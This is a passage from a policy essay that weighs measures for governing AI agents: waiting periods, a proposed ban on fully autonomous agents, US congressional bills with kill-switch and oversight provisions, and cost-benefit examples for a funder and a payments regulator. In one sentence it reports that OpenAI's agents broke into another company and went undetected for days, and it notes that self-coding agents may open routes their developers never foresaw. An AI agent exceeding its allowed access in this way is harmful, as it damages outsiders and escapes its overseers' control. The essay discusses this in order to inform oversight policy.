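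Rules written with the leading companies' help often favour them over smaller rivals. Amodei would reply that his rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period also hurts the company with the strongest new model most, so it is an odd way to protect a leader. But Karpf's point still holds as long as Anthropic alone decides how long it waits and can shorten the wait when a competitor catches up.

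### Barring fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues say developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond set limits, but they do not object to semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

Their case rests on a review of product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and research. They considered how 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and equity, are affected as people hand over more control. For some values, more autonomy brings both risks and benefits. An agent might help a blind person on a busy staircase, but agents can also take people's jobs. For privacy, safety and security, they found that the risks grow with autonomy. They consider the top level especially dangerous because an agent that writes new code may open routes that its developers never considered. Developers of less autonomous agents control what code the agent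 can reach, and can block it from contacting outsiders.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. The claim about harms is better supported than the claim about benefits. One possible benefit in the paper's own review is that more autonomous agents may find solutions to environmental problems that people would not have foreseen. The review also identifies kinds of harm without measuring them, so it cannot show that the harms outweigh the benefits in every use, which it would need to do to justify a ban on all such agents.

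Their historical example is a false alarm at the US air defence command, which they date to 1980. Computers indicated more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared different warning systems and found no attack. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, where one mistake could start a nuclear war and caution is worth the delay. It is a weaker argument about software in general, because people who approve hundreds of routine commands do not check each one that carefully.

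Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can, if anyone builds it. They are replying to people who favour full autonomy. Some hope that such a system would help to end hunger or climate change, and some researchers think it would have to be fully autonomous.

One objection to holding agents back is that it forgoes benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured just a few years later. People who die because a treatment came late don't appear in incident reports, so they are easy to overlook. The best reply is that most restrictions postpone benefits instead of cancelling them, and that people could get many of the same benefits from supervised systems. For example, a researcher can read an AI system's proposal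 for a drug before anybody makes it. This is a good defense of the milder measures, but it doesn't justify a permanent and general ban, because supervised systems will do some things too slowly or not at all, and nobody knows how much benefit would be lost.

A ban would also be the hardest of the five measures to correct, because it would stop people from gathering evidence about the agents it covered and a legislature would have to repeal it. A ban limited to particular uses, such as launching weapons or running AI research with nobody in charge, would require much less knowledge and give up far fewer benefits.

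### The bills in Congress

None of the main bills in the US Congress bans fully autonomous agents, though one comes close to banning them for AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious proposals on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for the evaluation of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

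| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who evaluates the models | Power over models | Limits on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | None described |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Must approve an advanced model before its release | None described |
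| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can block models that are unacceptably dangerous | Can require companies to keep within set bounds |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability would probably affect the choice between assistants and agents more than the testing would, because agents are more likely to harm outsiders directly. It would make agents more expensive to sell,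 especially those that cause the most damage, but wouldn't forbid them.

The bill's biggest weakness is timing. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The emergency power is for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs put it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Officials would have to know about the danger before they could use it, and in July OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had broken into another company.

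Earlier proposals this year had similar aims. In July, Ted Lieu and other members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own bill, as *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported.

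Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats control.

The objection that early rules favour large firms is strongest against licensing, as in the MONITOR Act. Preparing a model for approval costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If it cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of sales for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting models well below the frontier or by paying for the tests, as the SAFE AI Act partly does by using government evaluators. Large companies would still have some advantage, because they have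 lawyers and a long relationship with the regulator. This is a reason to license only the models that could do the most damage. The objection hardly applies to a rule about labelling an agent's actions in a log, which a small firm could follow cheaply.

Meanwhile, the executive branch is acting without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Such a deadline takes effect much faster than any of the bills would, but another president could drop it just as quickly.

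### Comparing the five measures

The entries in this table are judgements about a competent version of each measure, and they exclude the time a legislature would take to pass a law.

| Measure | Knowledge needed | Speed | Cost if mistaken | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding assistants and non-agentic systems | Very little, only that they may be worth having | Months for a better assistant, years for a new kind of system | The grant | Easy, at the next renewal |
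| Safer defaults | Which actions are hard to undo | Weeks, through a software update | Users' time, and false confidence if people stop reading requests | Easy |
| Staged release | What a serious failure looks like and how to count it | Weeks or months for each stage | Later benefits for people outside the trial | Easy for hosted agents until firms depend on them, impossible for open weights |
| Waiting period | Which models are much stronger, and which work improves the next one | At once inside a company | Days or weeks of research for each model, and perhaps a lead over rivals | Easy for a company, moderate for a law with an expiry date |
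| Bar on fully autonomous agents | Where full autonomy begins, and that harm outweighs benefit in every use covered | Months, to withdraw or redesign products | Everything such agents would have achieved | Hard, as little new evidence would appear |

The measures also affect different people. Funding and defaults mostly concern the products that households and firms use, while a waiting period concerns a handful of AI companies. Better logs on shopping agents would do little for someone worried about self-improving AI, and a waiting period would not help a bank whose customers lose money through those agents. The measures can therefore be used together, and the choice among them depends on which problems the person choosing wants to address.

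### A small funder

Suppose a foundation has $500,000 to spend and thinks agents are spreading too fast. It has read the evidence of harm from both assistants and agents, and knows that nobody has run a trial comparing them directly.

It could give the money to LawZero. Bengio estimates that LawZero spends about $1.7 million a month, so the grant would pay for about nine days of work. The grant might still be worthwhile because a successful Scientist AI could be enormously valuable, but larger donors and Nvidia already support LawZero. Paying to make an ordinary assistant slightly better would achieve less, because AI companies already spend far more on that.

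The missing trial looks like a better use of the money. The foundation could adapt the mock-office test of people's unaided skills for real offices. It would randomly assign 300 workers to use an assistant, an agent or neither for three months. At $1,000 per participant, this would cost $300,000 and leave $200,000 for staff and analysis. The trial could not show what happens when a whole industry changes, but it would test for one of the slow harms that firms rarely check.

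The result would be useful whichever design did better. If agents damaged people's skills no more than assistants did, the foundation would have a good reason to abandon part of its case against agents. The foundation can back a project that has a fair chance of failing, because if the trial failed when too many people dropped out, only the foundation would lose anything.

### A regulator

A financial regulator has to decide what to do about agents that make payments, using the same evidence as the foundation. The lack of a direct comparison, which gives the foundation a reason to spend money, is a reason for the regulator not to force every bank's customers to use one design. A mistaken rule would bind millions of people who never agreed to test the design.

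The regulator might require a one-day delay whenever an agent pays more than £1,000 to someone new, with a message that lets the customer cancel. Banks would also have to label payments that agents make. A ban on agents would be hard to justify on this evidence. Requiring customers to approve every payment would also be hard to justify, because people stop reading the requests.

Whether this would be worthwhile depends partly on how often agents make mistaken payments. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents make two million such payments a year, each delay costs people 50p in inconvenience, the average mistaken payment loses £2,000, and the delay prevents half of these losses. The rule then costs £1 million a year. If one payment in 1,000 is a mistake, losses without the rule come to £4 million, so the rule saves £2 million. If only one in 5,000 is a mistake, it saves £400,000 and is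 not worth having. The break-even point is one mistake in 2,000 payments.

The regulator does not know the true rate when it makes the rule, but banks could use the labels on the payments to measure it within a year. The rule could expire after two years unless the measured rate is above one in 2,000. The regulator could then act early on a modest guess and find out by a set date whether the guess was wrong.

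The foundation would probably find this rule too timid. It might think that a profession's loss of skill matters more than mistaken payments, and that the regulator is dealing with the harm that is easiest to count. It may be right. But a financial regulator has no authority over how accountants keep their skills, and it would need evidence that does not yet exist before asking for that authority. The foundation's trial could supply some of that evidence.
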